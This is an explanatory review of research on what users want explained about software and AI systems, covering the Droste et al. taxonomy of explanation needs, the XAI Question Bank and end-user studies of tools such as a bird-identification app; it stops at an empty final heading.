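# What users need explained about AI systems: categories of explanation needs and how to elicit them

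## What counts as an explanation need

An explanation need is a gap in a user's knowledge about a software system that the user wants to close. Someone who uses a chatbot, a route planner or a photo classifier may wonder why it produced a particular output. They may also wonder how to change a setting, what a label on the screen means, who can read the data they typed in, or why a button has moved. All of these are explanation needs, but only the question about the output concerns the inner workings of a model.

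Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining AI models and their outputs. Requirements engineers, who work out what software has to do and for whom, see explainability more broadly, as a quality of any software, with or without AI, like security or usability. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) dates this view to 2019. But researchers on human-computer interaction were using explanations to help people learn software well before XAI existed as a field, as *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2026) points out. Much of the recent work on explanation needs comes from the software engineering group at Leibniz University Hannover, and the same few authors recur across the papers. Agreement on terms among these papers is therefore weaker evidence of a wider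 consensus than their number suggests.

A user has an explanation need when they lack some piece of knowledge and want it. Unterbusch and colleagues define the term as "a knowledge gap that a user intends to close". Few people know how their phone compresses a voice message and few care, so that gap rarely produces a need. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) keeps the same idea. Some papers use "explainability need" to mean the same thing, but Unterbusch and colleagues reserve that term for a demand on the system, so anyone comparing papers has to check which sense each one uses.

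### The parts of an explainable system

In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) supplied the definition that most later work builds on. They reviewed 229 publications from computer science, philosophy, psychology and other fields, found that definitions of explainability varied considerably, and settled on their own after a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Under their definition, a system S, such as a phone app that classifies photos of moles, is explainable exactly when some entity E gives an addressee A information I that enables A to understand an aspect X of S in a context C.

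| Part | What it stands for | In the skin-check app |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | The software in question, which need not contain AI | The app |
| Aspect (X) | What about the system someone wants to understand | Why the app rated this mole suspicious |
| Addressee (A) | The person who receives the explanation | The patient who took the photo |
| Context (C) | The situation: person, system, task and surroundings, including time pressure and stakes | At home, worried, deciding whether to see a doctor |
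| Explainer (E) | Whatever supplies the information | The app itself, or another program such as a clinic's patient portal |
| Information (I) | The explanation | The photo with the irregular border marked, and two sentences of text |

Under this definition, whether a system is explainable depends on the aspect, the addressee and the context. For example, an app's ratings may be explainable to a patient even if its data storage is not.

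Chazette and colleagues collected the aspects of a system that earlier authors had thought worth explaining: the system in general, its reasoning processes, its inner logic, the internals of its model, its intention, behaviour, decisions and performance, and its knowledge about the user or the world. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith's *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"* lists the publications behind each aspect. Thirteen named the inner logic, twelve the reasoning processes, eleven the model's internals, and only five the system's knowledge about the user or the world. The list does not include how to operate the software. It records what researchers had chosen to study and is a poor guide to what users ask.

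The explainer can be separate from the system it explains. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) illustrates this with a smart coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee at the machine and gives up. The explanation reaches him later, in a different place, through a notification from his smart-home app.

Under the 2021 definition, an explanation succeeds if it leads to understanding. Chazette and colleagues chose this test partly because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires or usability tests. Leue and colleagues prefer a softer wording, in which an explanation only has to contribute to understanding, because one piece of information seldom settles a question and people usually explain things to each other over several turns until the need is sufficiently met. The softer wording suits a chatbot that takes follow-up questions,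 but the stricter test is fairer for a permission notice that appears once, with no chance to follow up.

Unterbusch and colleagues formally define an explanation need using the same six parts. The need exists when an addressee has incomplete knowledge about an aspect of a system in some context and requests information from an explainer that would help them understand that aspect.

### How the need changes with the aspect and the addressee

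The skin-check app comes from Droste, Deters and colleagues, who argue in *Peeking Outside the Black-Box* that developers of AI systems should look beyond explanations of the model. Their scenario is hypothetical, so it shows which needs can arise but not how often.

The patient may have questions about different aspects of the app, such as why it rated the mole suspicious, what "malignant" means, how close to hold the camera, or where the photo goes after the upload. Each question calls for different information, and a heat map over the photo would help only with the rating. The camera question also matters because, as Droste and colleagues note, a patient who submits an unsuitable photo may get a wrong diagnosis.

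If the user is a dermatologist instead of a patient, the aspect is still the diagnosis, but the explanation need changes. The dermatologist wants to know why the app arrived at this diagnosis instead of another, to check it, and doesn't need the definition of melanoma that the patient needs to follow the diagnosis. Their needs also differ on privacy. The dermatologist may be satisfied to know that nobody misuses the patients' data, while the patient may want to know exactly how the app stores and processes the picture.

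### Interpretability, and local and global methods

Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model and its reasoning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats it as a passive characteristic of a model and contrasts it with explainability, which covers the active steps a model takes to clarify its internal functions. A decision tree with four branches is interpretable in this sense because a person can read the reasoning off it, whereas a neural network with millions of weights needs an added method to explain it. However, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, observe that authors sometimes treat the two words as synonyms. A supplier that calls a product "explainable" may be referring only to the model's outputs.

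XAI researchers usually divide their methods into local and global ones. A local method explains a single output. For the skin-check app, it might highlight the patches of one photo that pushed the rating towards "suspicious". A global method explains the model as a whole, for instance by showing which colours and shapes raise the rating across all photos. Both take the model as the aspect to explain, so neither answers a patient's questions about the interface (how to hold the camera), dermatological vocabulary (what a medical term means) or the operator's handling of data (who has access to the picture).

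In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people about programs they had recently used and sorted the 315 explanation needs they found into five categories: interaction, system behaviour, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and user interface. Only 15 of the needs concerned an algorithm or its output, so methods that explain only those would leave out the other 300. Most respondents had messengers, office programs and web services in mind, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for AI products, where questions about outputs may well be more common.

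### Needs, requirements, feature requests and complaints

Users have explanation needs, systems respond with explanations, and developers commit to explainability requirements, which state what the system must explain, to whom, when and how. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, add that a requirement should also specify the level of detail and the criteria for checking it. Leaving these points open leads to inconsistent explanations that nobody can validate, but specifying too much may make the requirement impossible to build.

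The patient's question about the photo could lead to a requirement that, before a patient's first upload, the app shows in at most three sentences where it stores the photo, who can see it and when it deletes it. In a test with ten patients, at least nine must be able to answer those three questions afterwards. The team could also respond to the need in other ways. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three responses: a direct reply to the user, an explanation inside the app, and a change to the system that prevents or reduces the need. Here, the team could answer the patient's email, add the notice, or process photos on the phone so that they never leave it, in which case most of the question would no longer arise.

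Requirements engineers don't all distinguish needs from requirements in the same way. Groen, Deters and colleagues (2026) report in *Stakeholderbedarfe als neues RE-Artefakt für Querschnittsqualitäten* that the International Requirements Engineering Board, a professional body, defines a requirement as a need that a stakeholder perceives, which doesn't separate the two. Groen and colleagues use "stakeholder need" to mean an expectation that people have of software in general, before they encounter any particular system, which is broader than a knowledge gap. For example, a person's general wish to know what happens to their data is a stakeholder need, while the question of where a particular app keeps a particular photo is an explanation need in the narrower sense that researchers use when they code survey answers and app reviews.

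Feature requests and complaints are harder to separate from explanation needs, because users often phrase them as questions. It helps to check whether information alone would settle the matter. Unterbusch and colleagues exclude rhetorical questions, which expect no answer, and direct requests for action, which reveal no gap in knowledge. For the remaining reviews, they ask whether the knowledge gap is the user's only problem. "Why does the app force portrait mode?" can count as a plain explanation need. When a reviewer writes that an app keeps getting worse and asks why the developers do this, the gap is secondary, because an explanation may help the user understand but won't fix the underlying problem. Many remarks are mixed. In an example from Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, a user who writes "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" is asking for a reason but probably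 also wants the offline mode back.

Even trained researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation need. In the study by Unterbusch and colleagues, one coder (a person who assigns each user statement to a category) tentatively marked 130 of 1,730 app reviews as containing a need. Two other coders rejected 48 of these, and later discussion removed another five, so about four in ten were dropped and 77 remained. Burgath and colleagues asked employees of a German company to note explanation needs beside written descriptions of software. They had to set aside 20 of the 173 remarks, including "This should be possible without a name", which is a feature request.

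### Explicit and implicit needs

A need is explicit when the user states it as a question or a request for information, and implicit when a researcher infers it from expressed confusion, surprise or uncertainty. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider give "Why does the app require access to my location?" as an example of an explicit need. In their example of an implicit need, a user reports that the app asks for the location at every start and that the purpose is unclear to them. In their survey of everyday software, Droste and colleagues also identify unspecific needs, where respondents indicate that they want something explained but don't say what.

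The definition of an explanation need greatly affects the count. Unterbusch and colleagues accept a review only if the user explicitly raises a question or expresses a need for an explanation, but they apply this rule generously. One of their examples is a user who describes a credit score going up and then down and concludes, "This doesn't make sense." Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider also accept implicit needs. Of the 2,185 reviews with a need in their collection, 1,457 are labeled "explicit" and 728 "implicit", so counting only explicit needs would have excluded a third of them. The sampling deliberately covered both kinds, so the proportion among app reviews at large may differ. The drawback of including implicit needs is that the researcher has to decide what a puzzled or annoyed user would have asked.

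### Why needs have to be found out

Developers cannot work out from a system's design alone what its users will want explained, partly because what a user already knows can determine whether they need an explanation at all (*Identifying Explanation Needs*, 2025). In *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, Groen, Deters and colleagues describe four types of user, which they admit are clichés. A technically confident user may only want to hear about shortcuts, while a beginner needs the basic steps. A sceptic wants a detailed account of how the system reached its answer. A carefree user should be told about the system's limits so that they don't trust it blindly.

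Carefree users, who trust a system blindly, may feel no gap in their knowledge and ask nothing. They then have no explanation need as researchers define it, even if a warning would be useful. Users may also feel no need for information that the law requires a company to give. Groen and colleagues caution that a team that considers only what users expect to hear may neglect its duty to inform under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. A list of explanation needs covers what people want to know, so a team has to use other sources to add what they should know.

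Explanation needs also vary with the system. The 13 employees in the study by Burgath and colleagues produced 105 needs for a specialised program for designing electrical grids and 48 for Microsoft Teams, although the descriptions of Teams contained slightly more steps. Unlike Teams, the grid program was new to the company, so the difference may reflect familiarity as much as the software itself.

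Developers also cannot avoid the work by explaining everything to everyone. Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations users do not need can add to their mental effort, and Chazette and colleagues found publications reporting that too much information overwhelms people. For example, a dermatologist who has to dismiss a definition of melanoma before every result is worse off than one who sees no definition.

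## The five categories and the survey that produced them

A taxonomy that sorts explanation needs into categories and subcategories can give requirements engineers a checklist of what users may need explained. The existing taxonomies that Droste and colleagues found mostly classified methods for explaining AI models, or the purposes and audiences of explanations. Unterbusch and colleagues had classified users' needs from app reviews, but Droste and colleagues saw two weaknesses in that source. App reviews cover only smartphone apps, and few people write one unless something has badly annoyed them, so reviews miss smaller points of confusion. Droste and colleagues therefore asked people directly about the software they used in daily life.

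### How the survey worked

Droste and colleagues ran an online questionnaire in German and English from January to March 2023, having reworded some questions after eight people tried it out. They recruited participants through networking platforms such as LinkedIn and their university's notice board. The 84 people who completed the questionnaire are a convenience sample, made up of whoever responded rather than people chosen at random.

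Each participant named the three software systems they had used most recently, which gave 252 names, including repeats. Participants then answered six open-ended questions about each system. One question only asked them to recall a time they had used the system. The other five asked about the same topic in different ways to help them remember. For example, they asked what had frustrated or confused participants, what questions they had about the software, and whether there was anything else they would like to know.

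Droste and colleagues never asked participants whether they wanted an explanation, because earlier research suggested that people tend to say yes whether or not they need one. The researchers call this affirmation bias, and it can lead a team to build explanations that nobody uses. They also wanted to avoid hypothetical bias, which arises when people say what they would want in a situation they have not experienced. Participants chose systems they had recently used, so their answers were about things that had happened to them.

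The researchers also tried not to steer participants towards a topic. They asked whether anything had confused participants, because asking about the system's behaviour would probably have produced more needs about system behaviour. They acknowledge that some steering remained. People who think back to moments of frustration and confusion will mostly remember tasks they got stuck on, but a person can wonder where a messenger stores their photos without ever getting stuck. The survey may therefore overstate the share of questions about operating software and understate the share about data.

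### From answers to 315 needs

Participants described their experiences and did not list explanation needs, so three of the researchers identified the needs in the answers. They did this in three rounds and developed the categories as they went.

In the first round, all three labelled the answers as containing an explicit need, an implicit need, an unspecific need or no need. For implicit needs, they looked for trigger words suggesting, for example, that something was not obvious or seemed questionable. They had drawn up their guidelines by labelling the first five participants' answers and discussing the results. They then worked through the whole data set in two halves, noting possible categories. They developed the five categories from these notes, tried them out on the same five participants' answers and adjusted them.

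In the second round, two coders assigned the needs to the five categories, again one half at a time, and noted possible subcategories. In the third, two coders sorted the whole set into those subcategories in a single pass. When the two disagreed, they consulted the third researcher. Kappa, a measure of agreement between coders that corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 over the three rounds, which researchers conventionally interpret as substantial to almost perfect.

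The coders identified 315 explicit and implicit needs, an average of 1.25 for each system that participants named. The subcategory counts add up to 315, so each need appears in only one subcategory. If a remark touched on both privacy and the interface, the published figures include it under only one of them.

Droste and colleagues fit all of these needs into the taxonomy. This is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because they had derived the categories from the same answers. A better test is whether questions from other users about other software also fit.

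### The categories and their subcategories

Interaction needs are about how to use the software, and system behaviour needs are about what the software does and why. Domain knowledge is the background a person needs to understand a system, such as the vocabulary of tax law in a tax program. Privacy and security needs are about how data is handled and protected, and user interface needs are about how the screen is designed and changed. Four of the five categories have subcategories, for a total of eleven. The examples are shortened from the survey.

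| Category | Subcategory | What the user wants to know | Example | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Operation | How to carry out a specific action | How to set filters that sort e-mails into folders | 105 (33.3%) |
| Interaction | Navigation | How to reach a view or a part of the system | Where the podcasts end up after saving | 30 (9.5%) |
| Interaction | Tutorials | How to use a new system or feature from scratch | The program has so many features that it took long to learn | 24 (7.6%) |
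| System behaviour | Unexpected system behaviour | Why the system did something other than expected | Why the events of a shared calendar were inaccessible | 50 (15.9%) |
| System behaviour | Bugs and crashes | What an error means and what lies behind it | The error messages make no sense | 24 (7.6%) |
| System behaviour | Algorithm | How an algorithm works or why it gave an output | What the search function can do | 15 (4.8%) |
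| System behaviour | Consequences | What the system will do if the user takes some action | Whether messages will arrive if the other person lifts a block | 6 (1.9%) |
| Domain knowledge | System-specific elements | What something unique to this system is or does | Why a business account lacks some videos | 14 (4.4%) |
| Domain knowledge | Terminology | What a term in the software means | What "experimental sharpening" is | 13 (4.1%) |
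| Privacy and security | Privacy | Whether and how the system stores and processes the user's data | Which personal data the system stores | 15 (4.8%) |
| Privacy and security | Security | What protects the data and the system, and where they are vulnerable | How safe the end-to-end encryption is | 8 (2.5%) |
| User interface | None | Why the interface looks as it does, or what has changed | Some functions moved after an update | 11 (3.5%) |

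Interaction accounts for 159 of the 315 needs (50.5%) and system behaviour for 95 (30.2%). Domain knowledge has 27 needs (8.6%), privacy and security 23 (7.3%), and user interface 11 (3.5%). The largest subcategory, operation, has more needs than these last three categories combined. A help page or a colleague could answer most of these questions.

The "algorithm" subcategory, the nearest to XAI, contains 15 needs, only 4.8% of the total. XAI methods arguably also help with some unexpected behaviour, since a user may be puzzled by an output without suspecting that an algorithm is involved. But even if they could meet every need in the system behaviour category, including those about error messages and crashes, they would cover less than a third of the needs participants reported. They would also not meet every need under "algorithm". For example, a user who is unsure what a search function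 can do needs a description of its abilities, and a list of the factors behind one search result would help little.

Droste and colleagues expected the objection that interaction needs shouldn't make up such a large share, because a well-designed program doesn't have to explain how to use it. They reply that good usability reduces these needs, but that no team can realistically make a complex program easy for every group of users. They suggest optional explanations, which can guide inexperienced users without getting in the way of experienced ones. The objection still has some force for individual needs, such as when many users can't find a setting that the team could simply move.

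### Where one category ends and another begins

The coders followed written guidelines. Droste and colleagues published these with the questionnaire and the coded data as *Supplementary Material* (2024), but withheld the participants' original answers for privacy reasons. The definitions in the paper are enough to classify many borderline cases, and its examples show where the boundaries between categories are less clear.

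The scope of a question determines which kind of interaction need it expresses. Someone who asks how to export a file has an operation need, someone who cannot find the export page has a navigation need, and someone who has just installed the program and doesn't know where to start needs a tutorial. Navigation needs can also resemble privacy needs. In the podcast example, the participant found it unclear where the app saved their podcasts, and the coders chose navigation because the participant presumably wanted to get to the files. Another participant, who found it unclear which personal data a system stored, had a privacy need because they wanted to know how the system treated that data.

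Two of the subcategories of system behaviour differ in timing, since users ask about consequences before they act and about unexpected behaviour afterwards. Droste and colleagues use the "bugs and crashes" subcategory when users themselves connect unwanted behaviour with an error or a crash. The coders therefore didn't have to find out whether the software had really malfunctioned, so the 24 needs in this subcategory don't measure how many faults participants encountered.

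The shared calendar is a harder case. The participant wondered why they could not access its events, and the coders classed this as unexpected system behaviour. That fits the definition, since the participant expected to see the events and the system didn't show them. A slightly different wording would have put the same problem elsewhere:

- "How do I open a shared calendar?" is an operation need.
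- "The calendar crashes whenever I open it, what is wrong?" belongs under bugs and crashes.
- "What can the members of a shared calendar see?" concerns a system-specific element.
- "Who can see the appointments I enter?" is a privacy need.

The first three users may all have the same problem, for instance that the calendar's owner never gave them full access. The categories sort questions by what the user wants to know, not by the cause of the problem, so a team still has to investigate before it can write an explanation or fix anything.

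Another participant asked why some videos were not available through their business account. The coders classed this as a system-specific element, under domain knowledge, probably because the answer depends on what a business account includes. Droste and colleagues mention the privileges of different account types as a typical example of such elements. The calendar question was classed differently, although that user also expected to see something and could not, and the answer may also depend on the privileges of the person's account. Two careful coders could therefore classify the same access problem differently, so a team that reuses the categories should decide in advance how to treat such problems and record the decision.

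Questions about why a system asks for certain information are similarly hard to categorize. Droste and colleagues put the question of why a registration form requires specific details under system-specific elements, but they give the question of why an app needs access to the phone's contacts as an example of a privacy question. The registration question may come from curiosity about the service and the contacts question from worry about the data, but a coder with only one short sentence to go on will often be unable to tell.

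Groen and colleagues defined the privacy category more precisely when they compared the taxonomy with a separate classification of people's needs regarding personal data. They assign questions about organisational safeguards, such as rules on which employees may open a file, to privacy, and questions about technical safeguards, such as encryption, to security. Security needs can also concern data that isn't personal. Questions about what privacy rights people have in general and how to exercise them fall under terminology, while questions about how much control users have over their own data in a particular system fall under privacy. For example, "What is the right to erasure?" is a terminology need, and "Can I have my photos deleted from this app?" is a privacy need.

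User interface needs overlap with interaction needs when a design changes. One survey participant was confused about functions that had moved after an update, and the coders assigned this to the user interface category. If the participant had only asked how to get to one of those functions, it would have been a navigation need. Obaidi and colleagues have a useful rule for such cases in their newer taxonomy for app reviews. When a login page has changed, they check whether the user wants the reason for the change or wants to know how to sign in. In terms of the five categories, the first is a user interface need and the second is an interaction need. The figure of 3.5% probably understates how often the interface is at fault, because many problems that a confusing interface causes will show up as questions about operation or navigation.

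A label also loses detail that a team may need later. As Obaidi and colleagues point out, "unexpected behaviour" records only that there was a discrepancy. Only the original statement shows whether the user lost data, got a wrong result or noticed the program had slowed down, so it makes sense to keep it next to the label.

### Differences between types of software

Droste and colleagues also sorted the 252 systems by type, using an existing classification of software. Communication and information software, such as messengers and e-mail programs, was the most common type. Other types included web applications, such as social networks and online banking; productivity and creativity software, such as office programs; and systems software, such as password managers and antivirus programs. The table leaves out types with fewer than ten mentions, which together cover 18 systems and 21 needs.

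| Software type | Systems | Needs | Interaction | System behaviour | Domain knowledge | Privacy and security | User interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and information | 94 | 118 | 52 (44.1%) | 40 (33.9%) | 5 (4.2%) | 16 (13.6%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Web applications and services | 56 | 70 | 37 (52.9%) | 22 (31.4%) | 5 (7.1%) | 2 (2.9%) | 4 (5.7%) |
| Productivity and creativity | 37 | 44 | 33 (75.0%) | 7 (15.9%) | 3 (6.8%) | 0 | 1 (2.3%) |
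| Entertainment and education | 26 | 38 | 15 (39.5%) | 15 (39.5%) | 6 (15.8%) | 2 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Systems software | 11 | 10 | 2 (20.0%) | 4 (40.0%) | 1 (10.0%) | 3 (30.0%) | 0 |
| Design and engineering | 10 | 14 | 10 (71.4%) | 3 (21.4%) | 1 (7.1%) | 0 | 0 |

Interaction needs dominate in office and design software. Droste and colleagues suggest that these programs offer many tools, some of them hard to figure out, and that most of their behaviour follows directly from the user's input, so users have less of it to wonder about. They attribute the larger share of domain knowledge needs in entertainment and education software to factors such as subscription models and different ways of organising content. They link the privacy and security needs in communication software to the personal information people store and share there. These interpretations are plausible, but the researchers arrived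 at them after seeing the numbers and did not test them.

Several of the percentages rest on very few needs. The 20% for interaction in systems software is two needs out of ten, and the 30% for privacy and security is three. If the needs were independent draws from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 51% for the two out of ten, and from about 61% to 85% for the 33 out of 44 needs in productivity software that concern interaction. The real uncertainty is larger, because needs from the same person or about the same product are likely to resemble each other. The survey therefore supports the claim that people ask more about interaction in productivity software than in systems software, but it doesn't establish how much more. Droste and colleagues concede that the pattern for user interface needs, of which there are only 11, may be due to chance.

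The overall shares depend on which software the participants named. Communication software makes up 37% of the systems but accounts for 16 of the 23 privacy and security needs. A survey of people who mainly used office programs would have found far fewer such needs, and interaction would have accounted for well over half of the total. A team planning explanations for its own product should therefore look at the row for the most similar type of software before the totals, if that row contains enough needs.

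### The 2025 version

In 2025 Droste, Deters, Obaidi and Schneider, together with Klünder, published an extended article on the taxonomy, "Framing what can be explained", in the journal *Requirements Engineering*. Its subtitle calls the taxonomy "operational". The account by Groen and colleagues shows that the five main categories are unchanged. They describe terminology as covering technical or otherwise unfamiliar terms, including descriptions of workflows, which is somewhat broader than the 2024 wording. Someone who asks what "submit for approval" means in a program, and what the process involves, would have a terminology need under this description.

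Obaidi and colleagues trace both versions of the taxonomy to the same 84 participants and 315 needs, so the extended article does not provide an independent set of shares. Droste and colleagues repeat the participant and need counts in a 2025 conference summary. The three publications therefore count as one survey.

When Droste and colleagues published their 2024 paper, they had not yet tried the taxonomy in practice and named this as their next step. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), a case study at a large German IT consulting company, has since used it to collect explanation needs for a web-based personnel management program. According to Obaidi and colleagues, the researchers used the taxonomy while eliciting needs, but added fields such as the software feature and the part of the system concerned when they coded the answers and looked for duplicates. The five categories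 are too coarse for finding duplicates because two employees may both have an interaction need when one wants to request leave and the other wants to correct an address.

The taxonomy also lacks a clear place for some questions from other material. For app reviews, Obaidi and colleagues created separate categories for customer support, for hardware compatibility and for business matters such as price increases. A coder could force "Why did you increase the subscription price?" into system-specific elements, which covers subscription models. But the user is asking about a company's decision, and explaining how the subscription works would not answer the question.

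### Limits of the survey

Participants had to rely on memory, so Droste and colleagues asked about recently used software to make recall easier. But people often use such software all the time, and they may have forgotten what puzzled them as beginners. Programs that people open once a year, such as tax software, are less likely to appear, although Droste and colleagues use tax software to illustrate why people need domain knowledge. The survey may therefore understate the needs of new and occasional users.

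Of the participants, 64% were male, 35% female and 1% diverse. They were 18 to 72 years old, with an average age of 37.8, and 31% were students, some of whom also had jobs. People who found the survey through LinkedIn or a university notice board may be more comfortable with software than the average adult. Less experienced users might have asked more about terms and basic operation. Droste and colleagues planned to study the influence of culture, age and affinity for technology later, so the 2023 figures don't show how needs differ between such groups.

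The survey also relied only on self-reporting, so it missed any gap that participants had not noticed or chose not to describe.

The survey's date matters most for anyone working on AI products, because ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks when the survey opened in January 2023. The taxonomy covers questions that chatbot users might have, such as why the chatbot gave two different replies to the same question (system behaviour) or whether its provider uses their conversations for training (privacy), but the shares from 2023 cannot show how common such questions are.

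## What users ask about AI systems in particular

The 2023 survey was about everyday software, so the claim that AI users ask about more than outputs needs other support. *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, a 2024 position paper by Droste and colleagues, argues for it by analogy with software in general. Earlier papers had described explanations of how a program stores personal data (privacy), how to operate it (interaction) and what its terms mean (domain). AI products also store data, have controls and use specialised terms, so the paper concludes that their users can need these explanations in addition to interpretability. It doesn't claim that these four types are the only ones, and it notes a lack of research on what AI users need beyond interpretability.

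Droste and colleagues use the skin-check app to show what can go wrong when developers overlook the difference between a dermatologist and a patient. A dermatologist who cannot verify the app's diagnoses may distrust even correct ones, and a patient who gets an explanation meant for a specialist may be confused by it. But the scenario is hypothetical, and they asked no dermatologists or patients, so it is not evidence that people have these needs.

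*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) summarises several studies of clinicians that support part of the skin-check scenario. Clinicians who imagined using a model to assess health risks wanted to know which features it relied on. Others, who worked with a prototype for diagnosing cancer, also wanted to know what the model could and couldn't do in general and what its developers had designed it for. The dermatologist in the scenario asks only about individual diagnoses, but a real one would probably also want to know the app's weaknesses before using it on anyone.

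### The XAI Question Bank

Several researchers have classified users' needs by collecting the questions people ask. Brian Lim and Anind Dey did this in 2009 for context-aware applications, which adapt to circumstances such as the user's location. They studied the demand for intelligibility, meaning information that helps users understand what an application is doing and why. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports that Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions about scenarios involving such applications and sorted them into types. These types covered the application's inputs, its outputs, its logic (how, why, why not, what if, what else), how certain it was, and how users could control it.

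Liao and colleagues adapted this work to machine learning in their XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. They started from existing XAI methods and worked out which questions each could answer. For example, a method that ranks the features behind one prediction answers a "why" question, and one that finds a similar case with a different result answers "why not". They took four types from Lim and Dey (how, why, why not and what if) and added two about changing the result and three about the model's training data, output and performance. These last three call for descriptions more than algorithms. The table applies the nine types to the skin-check app.

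| Question type | What the user wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the developers trained the model on | Did the training photos include dark skin? |
| Output | What the system produces and how to use it | What should I do after a "suspicious" rating? |
| Performance | How well the system works and where it fails | How often does the app miss a melanoma? |
| How | How the system makes predictions in general | What does the app look for in a photo? |
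| Why | Why the system made this prediction | Why is this mole suspicious? |
| Why not | Why the system didn't make a different prediction | Why didn't the app rate the mole as harmless, as my doctor did? |
| What if | What the system would predict if something were different | Would the rating change if the mole were lighter? |
| How to be that | What change, usually the smallest, would lead to a different prediction | How much smaller would the mole have to be to count as harmless? |
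| How to still be this | How much could change without affecting the prediction | How far could a harmless mole grow before its rating changed? |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 user experience and design practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. Each practitioner first listed the questions users of their product would ask. The researchers then showed them cards with the question types and asked whether users raised such questions. This order let the practitioners name needs missing from the question bank.

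The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fit the nine types. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that made sense only for a particular product, such as a request for an article summary. They put the remaining 24, about one in six of the questions that could apply to AI products generally, in a new category called "others". These questions were about how the system changes over time, what a term means, why the system uses a certain kind of data, and what other people's experience with it has been.

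"Why" and "why not" questions often ranked highest, and they came up for every product. One practitioner worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, whose users needed to know the reason for a delay to decide what to do next. Nobody can change the weather, but a phone call may solve a smaller problem. The practitioners complained that the available methods explained "why" but not "why not". A sales forecasting tool could report that a pair of jeans would sell badly because of its boot cut, but its users also wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

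The practitioners also reported that people asked about training data and outputs mostly at the beginning, when they were deciding whether and how to use a system, and tended to ask "why" questions after a surprising result. A team that studies only experienced users may therefore miss much of what newcomers want to know.

The practitioners mentioned only three questions about changing the result. But commercial products at the time seldom explained how to change a result, and earlier research suggested that people ask for more kinds of explanation once they know these exist. The low number may therefore reflect what users thought they could get.

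The main weakness of the question bank is that it draws on design practitioners at a single company and not on end users, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. They had also told potential participants that the interview would be about users' needs for understanding AI, so the practitioners had little reason to bring up a confusing button or a worry about stored data. Other studies have the same problem. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) extracted the user questions stated or implied in 222 papers, and they point out that researchers had not always obtained such questions from actual users.

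### What end users added

*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) tested the question bank on people using an AI system. In spring 2022, the researchers watched 12 art historians search museum collections with imgs.ai, a tool that finds visually similar images. The participants spent about 25 minutes on a search related to their own research, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers did not encourage them to talk about explanations, so any questions came out of the task. Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions and noted every need the bank did not cover.

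They added 11 questions, after dropping any that would apply only to imgs.ai:

- Two concern the interface: what the system allows a user to do, such as uploading their own pictures, and what a particular button does.
- Two concern settings that the user can change, and how these affect the results.
- Four concern the results: where an item comes from, what range of material the results cover, how many there can be, and why the system shows certain items before the user has searched for anything.
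- The other three ask what an update has changed, whether the system learns from this user's own activity, and who made the system and is responsible for it.

The art historians often asked who had made the tool, which they connected with its reliability. Developers can't answer this question with an XAI method, but they could add a line about it to the start page.

Liao and colleagues considered some usability guidelines relevant to explainability but left them out of the question bank because the guidelines didn't tell designers how to act on them. Sipos and colleagues object that a need exists whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. This is a strong argument when the aim is to find out what users need, since a list limited to needs with known solutions will always make current methods look adequate. However, Sipos and colleagues reported which kinds of questions came up but not how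 often. Their 12 participants were also subject experts using one search tool, so the 11 additions show that the question bank has gaps but not how large they are.

In the summer of 2022, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The users ranged from beginners to experts on birds, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who developed it. The researchers turned the question bank into a survey and added a tenth category on transparency. Participants marked the questions they could already answer and those they were curious about.

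For every question, most or all participants said that they knew the answer, were curious to know more, or both. When then asked how much effort they would make to find out, half indicated that they wouldn't go far out of their way. One was happy for the AI to remain a black box: "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique." Those willing to contact the developers or experiment with the data worked with AI themselves. Ticking a box takes little effort, so a team that counts ticks will overestimate the demand for technical detail.

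When discussing how they used the Merlin app, all 20 users wanted information that would help them get better results. Some wanted to know what Merlin was good and bad at, and four had already played it non-bird sounds, such as other animals or their own bird impressions, to see when it failed. Four wanted more detailed results that they could check. For instance, if several birds sing at once, the app could mark the part of the recording where it detected each species.

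Eight participants asked Merlin to show how confident it was, and one of them wanted a percentage. Practitioners in the study by Liao and colleagues had repeatedly dismissed confidence scores, because users struggled to tell from a number whether they could trust the result. Both views may be right, since a birdwatcher who sees a low score can compare photos of the other species on the list, whereas a score offers little help to someone who cannot check the result. One participant wanted Merlin to say that it might not have found an exact match, or to name only the bird's family, either of which would express doubt without a number.

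Kim and colleagues also showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, such as a photo with the important areas highlighted. Fourteen participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Kim and colleagues suspect that participants wanted to learn from Merlin because it is better at identifying birds than most of its users. People would have less to learn from an app that automates something they already do easily, such as recognising a face.

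### Whether people open an explanation

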